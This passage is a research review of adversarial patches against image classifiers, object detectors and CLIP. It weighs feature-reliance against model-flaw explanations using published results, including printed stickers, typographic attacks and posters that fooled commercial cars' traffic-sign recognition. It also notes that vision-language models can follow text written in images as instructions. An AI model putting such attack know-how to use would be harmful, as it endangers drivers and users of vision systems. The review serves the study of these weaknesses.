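A targeted attack has to make the network report one specific class out of a thousand, so it tests both what a patch contains and how much influence it has. If a toaster patch works because it contains patterns the network associates with toasters, a person who identifies those patterns should be able to make a working patch from ordinary pictures. If the patch instead exploits a flaw in one network's weights, it need not contain anything a person could recognize or predict.

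### Two kinds of patch from the same network

Karmon and colleagues, whose repair maps rarely peaked at the patch, made two kinds of patch against Inception-v3. They optimized the first kind for one photograph and one position near a corner, where it didn't cover the main object. The second kind was universal. Some patches had valid pixel values, and others had values that no real image can have.

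The table shows how often the patches worked. The universal patches targeted 14 classes and sat in the same corner of the same 100 test images as in the repair experiment.

| Patch | Target class at 90% or more | Target class on top | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph and position, unrestricted values | 79% | 91% | 98% |
| Universal, unrestricted values | 43% | 89% | 100% |
| Universal, valid values | 28.3% | 74.1% | 78.9% |

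(The paper isn't consistent about the first figure, which it also gives as 75 successes in 100.)

When a single-image patch was shifted by one pixel in any direction, the network went back to the original class with high confidence. The patches also failed on other photographs unless the researchers moved a border of the surrounding photograph along with them, which suggests that the effective pattern included the pixels around the patch. Like the fixed-position patches that Pavlitskaya and colleagues made for YOLOv3, these patches can't have worked mainly by looking like an object.

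Karmon and colleagues describe fur, eyes, beaks and overall shapes of the target classes in the universal patches. These features were clearest in the patches with valid pixel values, some of which looked like miniature versions of the target. When these patches caused an error, the predicted class was the target 94% of the time, so they rarely worked just by disrupting the image.

Both kinds of patch fooled Inception-v3, so the network has both weaknesses, and the attacker's requirements determine which one the optimizer exploits. The fragile patches fit the model-flaw explanation better, while the universal patches fit feature reliance because their optimization selects against fragile patterns.

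The shift test does not directly test for bugs, though. Nakkiran and Crawford and colleagues identified bugs by trying perturbations on other networks, which Karmon and colleagues did not do with their single-image patches. A pattern that works only at one exact position could in principle still fool several networks there. Also, the researchers who judged that the universal patches resemble their target classes knew which class each patch was for.

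### Why a baseball is easier than a volcano

Some target classes were much easier to reach than others. The table gives a few of the values Karmon and colleagues report for universal patches with valid pixels. They label these values average target scores in one place and success rates in another.

| Original class | Baseball | Jaguar | iPod | Volcano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.06 |
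| Bullet train | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Brown bear | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Hatchet | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Academic gown | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Karmon and colleagues tentatively suggest that a baseball has local structure and a volcano has global structure. A small square can hold red stitching on white leather, but a volcano is a mountain with a particular outline against the sky. Feature reliance predicts this difference between targets if the network recognizes a class partly by the size of its parts. A flaw unrelated to the look of the class would not obviously make baseballs easier targets.

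The evidence is thin, however, because each target had only one valid-pixel patch, so a poor optimization run could make a class look difficult to target. The volcano patch with unrestricted values also worked at nearly every position on a photograph of a gondola, so a pattern covering 2% of the image can produce a strong "volcano" response, even if patches with valid pixel values rarely do.

The scores vary as much with the pictured object as with the patch. The iPod patch scored 0.91 on bananas and 0.01 on bullet trains, and almost no patch worked on academic gowns. Each patch has the same content in every row, so the rest of the picture must matter too, as it did when Kimhi and colleagues moved patches around.

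### Patches from an image generator

Fur and eyes in a patch suggest that the classifier is responding to them, but the patch might work because of fine detail that people overlook. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* describes a way to reduce this problem. The researchers adjusted the internal activity of BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures, instead of adjusting pixels, and pasted its output into photographs as a patch. The generator tends to produce coherent objects and textures, so a person can usually describe what is in the patch. They attacked a ResNet-50 with patches that covered one-sixteenth of the image.

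Some of the patches also had to look like something other than the target. For these, the researchers added the following penalty to the usual targeted loss, where $p$ is the patch and $c^{*}$ the target class:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \lambda_1\, TV(p) + \lambda_2\, L_D(p) + \lambda_3\, H(p) - \lambda_4\, L_{C'}(p, c^{*})$$

$TV$ is large when neighboring pixels differ sharply, so penalizing it discourages fine noise. $L_D$ is large when a network trained to spot generated pictures classifies the patch as generated. $H$ is large when a second classifier, $C'$, gives no class a high probability when shown the patch alone. The last term lowers the penalty when $C'$ does not classify the patch as the target.

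The researchers made 250 patches with each of seven methods and kept only those that the attacked network did not classify as the target when shown alone. Many of these still produced the target class when pasted into a scene. A patch can therefore work without being a picture of the target, even judged by the network's own classification. For example, stripes like those on a barber's pole helped produce "barbershop", and a certain type of skin helped produce "bikini". Both patterns plausibly appear with their class in training photographs.

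Patches optimized pixel by pixel, the method Brown and colleagues had used, were the least effective of the seven. The selection may partly explain this ranking, because discarding every patch that the network classified as the target removes the patches that most resemble the target.

As a control, the researchers shrank random photographs of the target class to the size of a patch and pasted them in. The average probability of the target class was 0.0024, barely above the 0.001 that each class would get if the network spread its probability evenly. Patches cut from the center of such photographs did no better, at 0.0018. These results extend the toaster control of Brown and colleagues to randomly chosen classes, and they are strong evidence against the idea that a patch works simply by showing the target.

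### Predicting an error with ordinary pictures

In a copy/paste attack, a researcher predicts that adding an unaltered picture of some object to another image will cause a particular mistake, then pastes it in. No optimizer has changed the picture's pixels, so a hidden pattern from an optimizer can't cause the mistake.

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made such predictions from the inside of GoogLeNet. They collected feature vectors from a million ImageNet photographs, grouped similar ones, and generated an image for each group to show what the network responds to. For each vector $\mathbf{h}$ they also estimated its support for a class $c$ as

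$$\mathbf{h}\cdot\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial \mathbf{h}}$$

which is the size of the vector multiplied by how fast the class's logit rises in that direction.

When Carter and colleagues compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", one group of activations that supported the shark looked like a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for red stitching on white leather and for white teeth in a pink mouth. So they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network changed its answer to "great white shark". When they made the baseball larger, the answer became "baseball".

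The researchers found similar errors for other pairs. Adding something that looked like a steam locomotive changed the label "snorkel" to "scuba diver", probably because the network used its locomotive detector to recognize metal air tanks. Adding noodles made the network more likely to label a frying pan a "wok", which the researchers thought was because noodles appeared with woks more often than with frying pans in the training photographs. The noodle error is a case of feature reliance. The baseball error is harder to categorize, because the detector is useful for recognizing both sharks and baseballs, and using it for both causes the mistake.

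In a larger test, Carter and colleagues tried ten pictures for each pair on 1,000 training photographs. The classifier's answer changed to the class they had predicted on about 2 in 5 photographs, and on about 1 in 2 when they could choose the best corner and size. They used a patch of random noise to check that the pictures weren't just covering up the original object. They acknowledge that optimized patches work far more reliably, that many comparisons between classes showed no such weakness, and that they tested only one network.

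The researchers who made patches with an image generator used them in the same way. Patches that made ResNet-50 classify bees as flies tended to contain colored circles, so the researchers guessed that a traffic light would have the same effect. In one photograph, pasting in a traffic light changed the classification from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%. A patch optimized pixel by pixel for the same error contained fine patterns but no coherent objects, so it was unlikely to lead anyone to try a traffic light.

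### Why the prediction matters, and how selection weakens it

A person who knows that a patch targets "fly" can probably see something fly-like in many colorful patterns, and nothing would count against that interpretation. The traffic light, by contrast, could have failed to cause the error. Its success is evidence that colored circles contribute to the error, because the circles are almost all it shares with the generated patches.

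The strength of that evidence depends on how many attempts the researchers made. For most attacks, they could try up to ten natural pictures, and they then displayed the 6 photographs out of 50 on which the target's probability rose most. If a random picture had a 5% chance of causing a given error by accident, at least one of ten would succeed 40% of the time. The displayed examples show that such errors exist, but not how often a person's interpretation of a patch is right.

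Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, addressed part of this problem by automating the search and counting the failures. For each pair of classes, their program did the following with a ResNet-18:

1. Make 30 patches with an image generator and keep the 10 most effective.
2. Compute the network's last feature vector for these patches and for 265,457 natural pictures.
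3. Select the 300 natural pictures whose vectors are most similar to those of the generated patches, leaving out any picture for which the network ranks the target among its top ten classes.
4. Paste these into 50 photographs of the original class at random positions and keep the 10 pictures that raise the target's probability most.

The program found working pictures for all nine ImageNet copy/paste attacks the researchers knew of. They then ran it on 5,000 pairs, matching each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most often confused with it. Of the resulting 50,000 natural patches, 3,451 (6.9%) made the network predict the target class at least half the time.

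Many of the successful patches had an obvious theme, such as cats, which made the network classify envelopes as cartons, or children, which made it classify a bicycle built for two as a tricycle. Casper and colleagues attribute these errors to biases in the training photographs, where cats presumably sit in cartons more often than on envelopes. They attribute other errors, such as parallel lines producing "spatula" and red cars producing "fiddler crab", to how the network represents what it learned. The first group fits the feature-reliance explanation. The second may reflect features that overlap inside the network, though the researchers did not measure overlap.

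Not every successful patch revealed something new. Some pictures resembled the target. For example, the patches that changed the classifier's label from hippopotamus to Indian elephant showed African elephants. In other cases the pictures had no common theme, or several possible ones. The program also seems to have selected and scored the patches on the same 50 photographs, which would inflate the 6.9%.

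The control is a fairer comparison because it used the same amount of screening. Patches cut from the center of target-class photographs succeeded at least half the time in 10.4% of cases. Between similar classes, real content from the target therefore works more often than the surprising pictures do. This result is compatible with the average of 0.0024 for unselected photographs because the conditions here were much easier. The classes were similar, the program kept only the best 10 of 300 pictures, and each patch covered 15% of the image.

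Natural patches rarely worked when the classes were unrelated. Casper and colleagues tried to make a classifier mistake ten kinds of clothing for ten traffic-related objects, such as a fire engine or a street sign. Only 1 of 1,000 natural patches succeeded at least half the time, although the generated patches usually did. More than half of the natural patches worked on at least one photograph, so they had some influence, but they were not universal.

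*Patch Shortcuts*, by Rosenzweig, Sicking and colleagues, found natural patches without using optimized ones as a guide. The team trained a BagNet, which scores each small region of an image separately, to decide whether a street scene contained a car. They then looked for regions that had a very high "car" score but contained no part of a car. Many showed buildings, plants or trash cans. When copied to other positions in the same picture, these regions also influenced a ResNet-50 trained on the same scenes. The two networks had evidently learned some of the same misleading cues, as feature reliance predicts. However, a choice between "car" and "no car" is far easier to change than one among 1,000 classes.

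### What optimization adds to a picture

Size partly explains why optimized patches work better than photographs. Toasters often fill much of the frame in training photographs, but a photograph shrunk to a quarter of the image's width shows a tiny toaster that has lost most of its detail. An optimizer selects patterns that work at the size of the patch. One generated patch that targeted "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the network classified it as a crane when it filled the whole image. The researchers suspect that shrinking it hid the fine crane-like detail and left the coloring and markings of a pufferfish. The baseball in the whale photograph likewise supported one class when small and another when large.

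But size can't be the whole explanation, because patches cut from the center of a photograph did no better than whole photographs, even though they should show parts of the object closer to their usual scale. Some crops would have missed the most distinctive part, but that is unlikely to explain an average as low as 0.0018.

Another possible reason that some natural pictures fail as patches is that their feature vectors are too short to outweigh the rest of the scene. The automated search could have missed this because it compared natural pictures with generated patches by cosine similarity, which measures the direction of the vectors but ignores their length. Short vectors would explain why natural pictures work between similar classes, where a small change in the features is enough, but fail between clothing and fire engines. This explanation would also connect the content of a patch with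 the long vectors that Yu and colleagues measured. Comparing the lengths of the two sets of vectors would be a simple test, but Casper and colleagues don't report one.

Fine detail probably contributes as well. Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches*, examined what a set of patches had in common. The patches hid people from YOLOv7, an object detector, so they had no target class. The researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of images, and rebuilt each patch $i$ as a weighted sum of the first $k$ patterns $E_j$:

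$$\hat{P}_i = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \lambda_{i,j}\, E_j$$

The rebuilt patches looked much like the originals but were far less effective, and four methods that were more elaborate did no better. So the patches share a broad structure, but much of their effect depends on detail that the reconstruction loses. But training on rebuilt patches made the detector more resistant to the originals, which suggests that the shared structure accounts for part of their effect.

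Bayer and colleagues also cite Tarchoun and colleagues, who found that small pieces of adversarial patches have higher entropy (more varied, less predictable pixel values) on average than pieces of natural images. This is consistent with a patch that packs many features into a small area, but equally consistent with one that combines unrelated patterns to exploit superposition.

### Can people work out what a patch exploits?

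The best test of the claim that patches look like their targets would be to show people unlabeled patches and ask them to name the class. The image-generator study includes the caveat that recognizing a class in a patch is much easier for someone who already knows the answer.

Casper and colleagues came close to such a test with planted triggers like those in their comparison of saliency maps. They used nine methods, including ordinary adversarial patches and patches from an image generator, to produce pictures that cause the planted error. Then they asked 1,000 people to use these pictures to pick the true trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

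The best methods included the two based on an image generator and the automated search for natural pictures, but no single method led people to the right answer more than half the time. Showing people the results of all nine methods together gave the highest average, though the margin was not statistically significant. When the trigger was an overall style, such as the look of jellybeans or wood grain, none of the methods helped much.

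People can get some information from a patch, but often not enough. The test covered only 12 triggers, and its results may not apply directly to ordinary networks. Casper and colleagues point out that training on a planted fault usually creates a very strong association, which may be easier to find than a natural weakness. The participants also chose from a list, which is easier than coming up with "traffic light" after looking at a bee-to-fly patch.

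### Written words as patches

A person can predict what patch will fool CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, without studying the network. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that CLIP often labels a picture according to the words written in it. When an apple had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it, CLIP identified the apple as an iPod, with more confidence than it had in the correct answer before, as Gizmodo reported.

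OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces some of CLIP's errors to units that respond to the same idea in several forms. One unit responds to spiders, the word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so pasting dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. OpenAI compares these attacks to adversarial patches but notes that they require only pen and paper.

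Written words are the clearest case of feature reliance. An attacker can choose one without an optimizer, and people can read it and see how it relates to the target class. CLIP probably learned to read words in pictures because captions often repeat them, so doing this helped it match pictures to captions. A word can also switch the label between unrelated classes, unlike the natural pictures that failed to get clothing classified as a fire engine.

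CLIP can also be fooled by changes that a person can't read. Fort (2021), in *Pixels still beat text*, pasted handwritten class names onto CIFAR-10 images. Adding the correct name raised CLIP's accuracy from 87.37% to 100% on all 10,000 test images, and adding a wrong name usually made CLIP choose that class. But a small perturbation of the whole image could then change the answer to a third class, even though a person could still read the word.

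Fort also confined the perturbation to the sticker, which made the attack weaker and often unsuccessful. In a few cases he moved a perturbed sticker with the word "deer" to new images. Both "deer" and the class targeted by the perturbation became slightly more probable, but CLIP again classified the images by the real object. The perturbation depended on the original image, much like the single-image patches of Karmon and colleagues, and it also weakened the effect of the word. These are individual examples without success rates, but they show both kinds of weakness in one model.

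Text in an image can still mislead newer models. Westerhoff and colleagues tested 99 vision-language models on SCAM, a collection of real photographs containing misleading words. The words reduced accuracy by 26% on average, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. *QuISE* (2026) describes attacks on models that answer questions about images. In some of these attacks, the model follows the written text as an instruction instead of doing the user's task. The ability to read is useful in such models, so training can't simply remove it.

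Researchers have also traced part of the mechanism to attention heads, the parallel attention computations within each layer of CLIP's image network. Some heads in the later layers pass information about written text to the class token. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, identified such heads in five versions of CLIP. Suppressing them improved accuracy under attack by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. Nobody has shown that a toaster patch depends on a similarly small and separable part of an ImageNet classifier.

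## What printed patches and unfamiliar models show

An attacker can copy an image file exactly, but printing a patch alters its colors, and photographing it tilts, shrinks and blurs it before it reaches the network. If the patch depends on an exact arrangement of pixels, these changes should ruin it. If it exploits a flaw in one network's weights, it might survive printing but have no effect on another network.

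Feature reliance predicts that a patch will survive printing and transfer to other networks, within limits. A network has to recognize real toasters from different angles and in different light, so the patterns it uses should stay recognizable under about as much change as real toasters do. If a patch works mainly by exploiting errors specific to one network, small changes should break it unless the attacker optimized it to withstand them. Superposition predicts transfer between networks whose features overlap in similar ways. It makes no clear prediction about printing, because a printer might spoil some of the interfering features and leave others intact.

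The salience explanation mainly predicts that a patch will work less well from farther away. When the camera is twice as far away, the patch takes up a quarter of the area, so it affects fewer cells and needs longer vectors in them to dominate the average. The training-objective explanation predicts that for any classifier with one label per image, there is a patch that fools it, but it doesn't predict that the same patch will fool two such classifiers.

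### The toaster sticker and the phone app

The photograph of the sticker beside the banana is evidence that the patch works when printed, but not that it transfers to unfamiliar models. VGG16, which classified the photograph, was one of the five networks Brown and colleagues had used to optimize the sticker. Their evidence of transfer came from a digital test on a network left out of the optimization, where the patch far outperformed a picture of a toaster.

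Brown and colleagues also tried a printed patch on Demitasse, another developer's image-recognition app for phones. The patch transferred to some extent, but only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture, more than in the banana photograph. A larger patch should help if the patch has to outweigh everything else in the picture. But this trial changed both the network and the medium, and they give no success rates. They suspected that printing was part of the problem, because they had not optimized the patch for it. Sharif and colleagues had done so in 2016 for eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.

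The sticker comes with instructions to keep it within 20 degrees of upright, roughly the range of tilts in the released code.

Brown and colleagues also made disguised patches that had to resemble a tie-dye pattern with a peace sign, and these kept much of their effectiveness. Very different arrangements of pixels can therefore produce the same wrong answer, although the optimizer had to find each one separately.

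### Ten printed patches beside nine objects

*Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* reports figures for printed patches. The researchers used their image generator to make 100 universal patches against ResNet-50, each disguised as something other than its target class. They printed the 10 with the highest average target probability and photographed each next to 9 objects, including a banana, a backpack and a toaster. ResNet-50 classified every object correctly without a patch.

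In the 90 photographs with a patch, the target class had a mean probability of 0.312, with a standard deviation of 0.318. That mean was more than half the mean for the same patches applied digitally. The patches can't have depended on exact pixel values, or the probability would have fallen to almost nothing.

Given this mean and spread, the target must have received more than 60% in at least one photograph and very little in many others. The photographs are also not independent, since each patch appears in nine of them and each object in ten.

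A typical patch would presumably do worse, because the researchers printed only the best 10 of their 100 patches. They had also optimized all 100 under simulated blur, noise, color changes, rotation and changes of perspective. They printed no ordinary pictures of the target classes for comparison, but such pictures had almost no effect digitally, so they are unlikely to have come close to 0.312 when printed.

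The same researchers tested transfer digitally. They optimized patches on an ensemble that included AlexNet, VGG19, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121, a vision transformer and two adversarially trained ResNet-50s, then tried them on an ordinary ResNet-50. Many patches failed, but a sizable fraction gave the target class an average probability above 0.1. Training on a varied ensemble therefore doesn't guarantee transfer, even to a network with the same design as two of the ensemble's members.

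### Angle and distance

In *Patch Attack Invariance*, Lennon, Drenkow and Burlina (2021) separated the effects of angle and distance by simulating a flat patch in three dimensions. They attacked ResNet-50 with patches for 15 target classes: five easy to reach, five of medium difficulty and five hard. For each kind of movement, they compared patches optimized at one fixed pose with patches optimized over a range of poses. The table shows the success rate averaged over all tested poses.

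| Movement of the patch (fixed pose → widest range) | Easy targets | Medium targets | Hard targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt within the picture (0° → any angle) | 0.08 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.49 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Turn away from the camera (0° → 60° either way) | 0.34 → 0.52 | 0.26 → 0.47 | 0.06 → 0.07 |
| Distance (7 units → 4 to 10 units) | 0.31 → 0.67 | 0.22 → 0.57 | 0.04 → 0.20 |

When the optimization included no tilt, patches for easy and medium targets succeeded almost every time while upright, but their success rate dropped as soon as they were tilted. A slight tilt would hardly stop ResNet-50 from recognizing a real object, so these patches depended on something more fragile than the target's appearance. When the optimization included every angle, patches for the easy targets worked at most angles. Since the network was the same in both cases, a patch's robustness depends largely on what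 the attacker optimizes for, as it did with the two kinds of patch that Karmon and colleagues made.

Optimization didn't help once a patch had turned too far from the camera. Success dropped steeply at about 60 degrees and was zero by 70 degrees in almost every case. A flat patch appears half as wide at 60 degrees and about a third as wide at 70, so most of its detail is gone by then. Larger patches also did better than smaller ones, even at distances the optimization had covered. Lennon and colleagues point out that a larger patch can show more detail, takes up more of the image and is more likely to hide the object, so this result can't distinguish salience from the other explanations.

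These experiments involved no printing. Tests with real prints generally agree that distance weakens a patch:

- In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025), a detector's average precision in the presence of a printed patch rose from 60% to 85% as the distance increased from 0 to 9 meters.
- *The Outline of Deception* (2025) reports that printed attacks on a traffic-sign classifier succeeded about equally often from different angles, but less often from farther away.
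- *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) used patches 24 centimeters wide, worn on the body, with 20 trials for each combination of distance and angle. They worked best at 1 to 1.5 meters and from directly in front.

Most tests of printed patches are less controlled than these. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) says that researchers often judge printed patches by eye or count successful video frames in ways that don't allow a fair comparison. *AdvScene* (2026) says that the evaluation of physical attacks is still limited.

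### Real light and simulated light

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, compared real changes in a printed patch's size, angle and lighting with digital imitations of those changes. They placed the patch in an indoor scene with objects such as a bottle, a cup and a tennis racket. The patch, made by Lee and Kolter's method, was designed to stop the YOLOv3 detector from finding objects anywhere in the picture.

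The geometric changes affected the digital and printed patches similarly, although the digital patch was somewhat stronger. The patch still worked when turned up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but lost its effect when rotated more than 20 degrees within the picture.

Changes in lighting, however, affected the real patch and its digital version differently. When the researchers brightened the real scene until parts of the image were overexposed, the patch stopped working, whereas the digital version worked at every brightness. Under colored light from a lamp, the detector's mean average precision (lower means a more effective patch) was 0.40 with the patch present. With their closest digital imitation of that light, it was 0.14, a gap of about 64%. Across the full range of colors, the real patch failed under hues between 200 and 300 degrees on the color wheel, roughly blue to violet,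 while the digital version was affected only slightly, and at different hues.

A likely reason is that colored light doesn't just shift colors. To a first approximation, a camera records the light in each channel multiplied by the share that the surface reflects:

$$I_c = L_c\,\rho_c, \qquad c \in \{\text{red, green, blue}\}$$

A red area of the patch with reflectances (0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and a green area with (0.1, 0.9, 0.1) differ by 0.8 in both the red and green channels under white light of (1, 1, 1). Under a blue lamp of (0.1, 0.1, 1), they differ by only 0.08, and both look nearly black. Overexposure also erases contrast, because the camera records every value above its maximum as the same value. A digital hue shift, however, moves both colors around the color wheel together, so they stay distinct.

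Without a patch, the detector still found the real objects at every hue, so the patch was more sensitive to light than the features the detector used to find those objects. This counts against the simple version of feature reliance, in which a patch is as robust as the things it imitates. But this patch had no target class, so it didn't have to imitate anything, and Schack and colleagues tested only one static scene. The result is better evidence of how far digital tests can mislead than of what a toaster patch contains.

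### Road signs and commercial cars

Road signs have been the main target of printed attacks since Eykholt and colleagues put stickers on stop signs in 2018. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. For years, though, most tests used research models, and the few on real cars each covered one car model.

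Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, on four recent car models. The attacks were meant to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph sign. The researchers had no access to the cars' software, so they optimized the stickers on two public detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector, driving past each sign three times.

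Only two combinations worked, both on the stop-sign recognition of a single car, and they worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the original papers had reported for transfer between research models.

A patch can fool the network and still have a low success rate in a car. Wang and colleagues found that three of the four cars kept a sign in memory after detecting it, even if the sign then disappeared for a full minute. To hide a sign from such a car, the attack has to work at every moment when the car might detect it. If there are 20 such moments and the attack has an independent 90% chance of hiding the sign at each, it hides the sign throughout only 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each of the 20 moments gives it an 88% chance of success.

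Sign memory can't explain all the failures, however, because all six attacks on a car without it also failed. The stickers probably did not transfer to that car's network, or its software differed from the research models in some other way.

A more recent attack did much better on cars. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a text-to-image model to create posters meant to fool cars into detecting a traffic sign. One of their stop-sign posters shows a ghost instead of the word "STOP". On two commercial cars, posters imitating a 5 km/h sign or a "children crossing" sign succeeded in 97% of runs. The cars' memory may have helped, because a single false detection can be enough.

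The digital comparison of transfer between detectors is more informative. An older attack that optimizes individual pixels had a 98.6% success rate on YOLOv3, the detector it was made for, but between 0.5% and 20.4% on seven others. The posters, optimized on YOLOv5, had an 82.2% success rate on that detector and between 42% and 100% on the other seven. When printed, the older attack worked only up to about 15 meters, even on YOLOv3, while the poster still worked at 30 meters.

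Coherent pictures thus transferred better than patterns optimized pixel by pixel, which fits feature reliance. So does another test, in which Ma and colleagues removed one trait of the sign from the description they gave the image model. The posters succeeded 62% of the time without the shape, 69% without the color and 82% without the text. People relied more on the text. Only 19% recognized a stop sign without it, compared with 35% without the shape. But a poster that keeps the shape and color of a stop sign still partly resembles one, so it isn't surprising that several detectors recognize it. A toaster patch that looks nothing like a toaster is harder to explain. The posters still succeeded 54% of the time when the description left out all these traits, which is more relevant to such patches.

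Posters that imitated stop signs succeeded in 85% of video frames in sunshine but 48% at night, while those that imitated speed-limit signs succeeded in more than 96% of frames in both conditions.

### The same patches on many classifiers

The largest test of transfer between classifiers was done digitally. Pintor and colleagues optimized ten patches on AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet, then tried them on a total of 127 networks. For a selection of these networks, the table shows accuracy before and after adding the patch, and how often the target class ranked first or in the top ten.

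| Network | Accuracy | Target first | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (used in optimization) | 69.7% → 28.9% | 43.1% | 83.9% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.6% → 41.2% | 10.6% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% → 46.9% | 9.0% | 48.2% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% → 54.1% | 1.7% | 14.1% |
| Extra training data, least resistant of three | 73.5% → 50.7% | 10.4% | 49.1% |
| Extra training data, most resistant of three | 83.8% → 77.4% | 0.8% | 12.5% |
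| Three adversarially trained ResNet-50s | 53.5–64.1% → 38.5–49.5% | 0.3–0.5% | 3.4–5.1% |

The last column shows that counting only first places understates transfer. GoogLeNet ranked the target first on just 9% of images, but in its top ten of 1,000 classes on nearly half. The patch evidently raised the target's score, though usually not enough to put it first. GoogLeNet was not used to optimize the patch, so an error confined to the three networks that were used would not explain the increase.

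The patches of Pintor and colleagues lowered the adversarially trained networks' accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points but almost never made them output the target class. Targeted patches can still work on such a network, as the textured patches of Yang and colleagues usually did, but a program had selected those using the attacked network's own outputs. The patches of Pintor and colleagues must therefore contain patterns that ordinary networks associate with the target class and adversarially trained ones mostly do not. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) notes that attacks on classifiers transfer better when the attacker starts from an adversarially trained network, and attributes this to features that different designs share.

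Kumar and Agarwal report more recent figures for the same patches. The target class was the top prediction on 7.0% of images for ResNet-50 and 0.7% for the transformer Swin-Tiny, about the same as for ViT-B/16. Adding random noise to the patched images made the patches more successful on all ten networks, which suggests that they don't depend on exact pixel values. With Gaussian noise, the rate rose from 46% to 78% on ResNet-18, from 7% to 28% on ResNet-50 and from 0.7% to 4.1% on ViT-B/16. The noise probably damaged the evidence for the real object more than it damaged the patch, as one would expect if the prediction depends on which is stronger. Kumar and Agarwal don't report accuracy with noise but no patch, so it isn't clear how much of the increase comes from noise alone.

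The success rates for transformers are low because the three networks used to make the patches are all convolutional. An attacker with access to a transformer does far better. *Seeing Isn't Believing* reports targeted success of 99.98% on ViT-B/16 with patches of 64 by 64 pixels, positioned using a saliency map. This result isn't evidence of transfer, because the method, though described as black-box, optimizes the patch using the attacked network's own output.

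Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made patches for four transformers that they had trained to tell whether a picture shows a person. The patches made the networks miss between 40% and almost 100% of the people, including 65% for a version of DINOv3, a model released in 2025. The patches were very large, at 30% to 60% of the image's size, and each was made for one network. Cools and colleagues describe their results as transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, but they transferred only the method of making patches.

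Transfer can also fail almost completely. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that a patch optimized on one segmentation network was of practical use only against that network. Transfer may be harder between segmentation networks than between classifiers because the patch has to change the predictions for many separate pixels.

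### Shared features or shared overlaps

Printed patches show that at least some patches work without exact pixels. They don't show that patches are stable in general, because attackers usually optimized them to work across changes of angle and size and sometimes printed only the best results, which discards fragile patterns. Still, an optimizer can only select sturdy patterns if they exist, and the networks evidently respond to many of them. The most persuasive cases are patches that survived a change the attacker had not prepared for, such as the toaster sticker, which still worked after being printed on an ordinary color printer.

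Transfer is harder to interpret because either explanation could account for it. If GoogLeNet and ResNet-18 both learned that certain patterns predict "electric guitar", a patch full of those patterns should affect both. But because of the similar overlaps that Stevinson and colleagues found, a patch that exploits interference in ResNet-18 could also cause the same interference in GoogLeNet, even if nothing in the patch predicts guitars in real photographs.

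The adversarially trained networks don't show which explanation is right either. The patches may fail to fool them because these networks use different features, or because, as Gorton and Lewis argue, adversarial training reduces the overlap between features. Shared training data can't fully account for the results under either explanation. Nearly all these networks learned from ImageNet, yet the rate at which they ranked the target class first ranges from 61% for SqueezeNet to less than 1% for several others. Some of that gap may exist only because a more accurate network has stronger evidence for the real object, which the patch fails to outweigh.

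Researchers could remove that last complication by measuring how much the patch raises the target's logit on each network. They could then test the feature and overlap explanations by comparing networks trained on the same photographs but with different amounts of room for their features. A patch that transfers because of overlaps should lose its effect on networks with enough room to keep the relevant features apart, while the extra room should make little difference if the patch transfers because it contains real evidence for the target.
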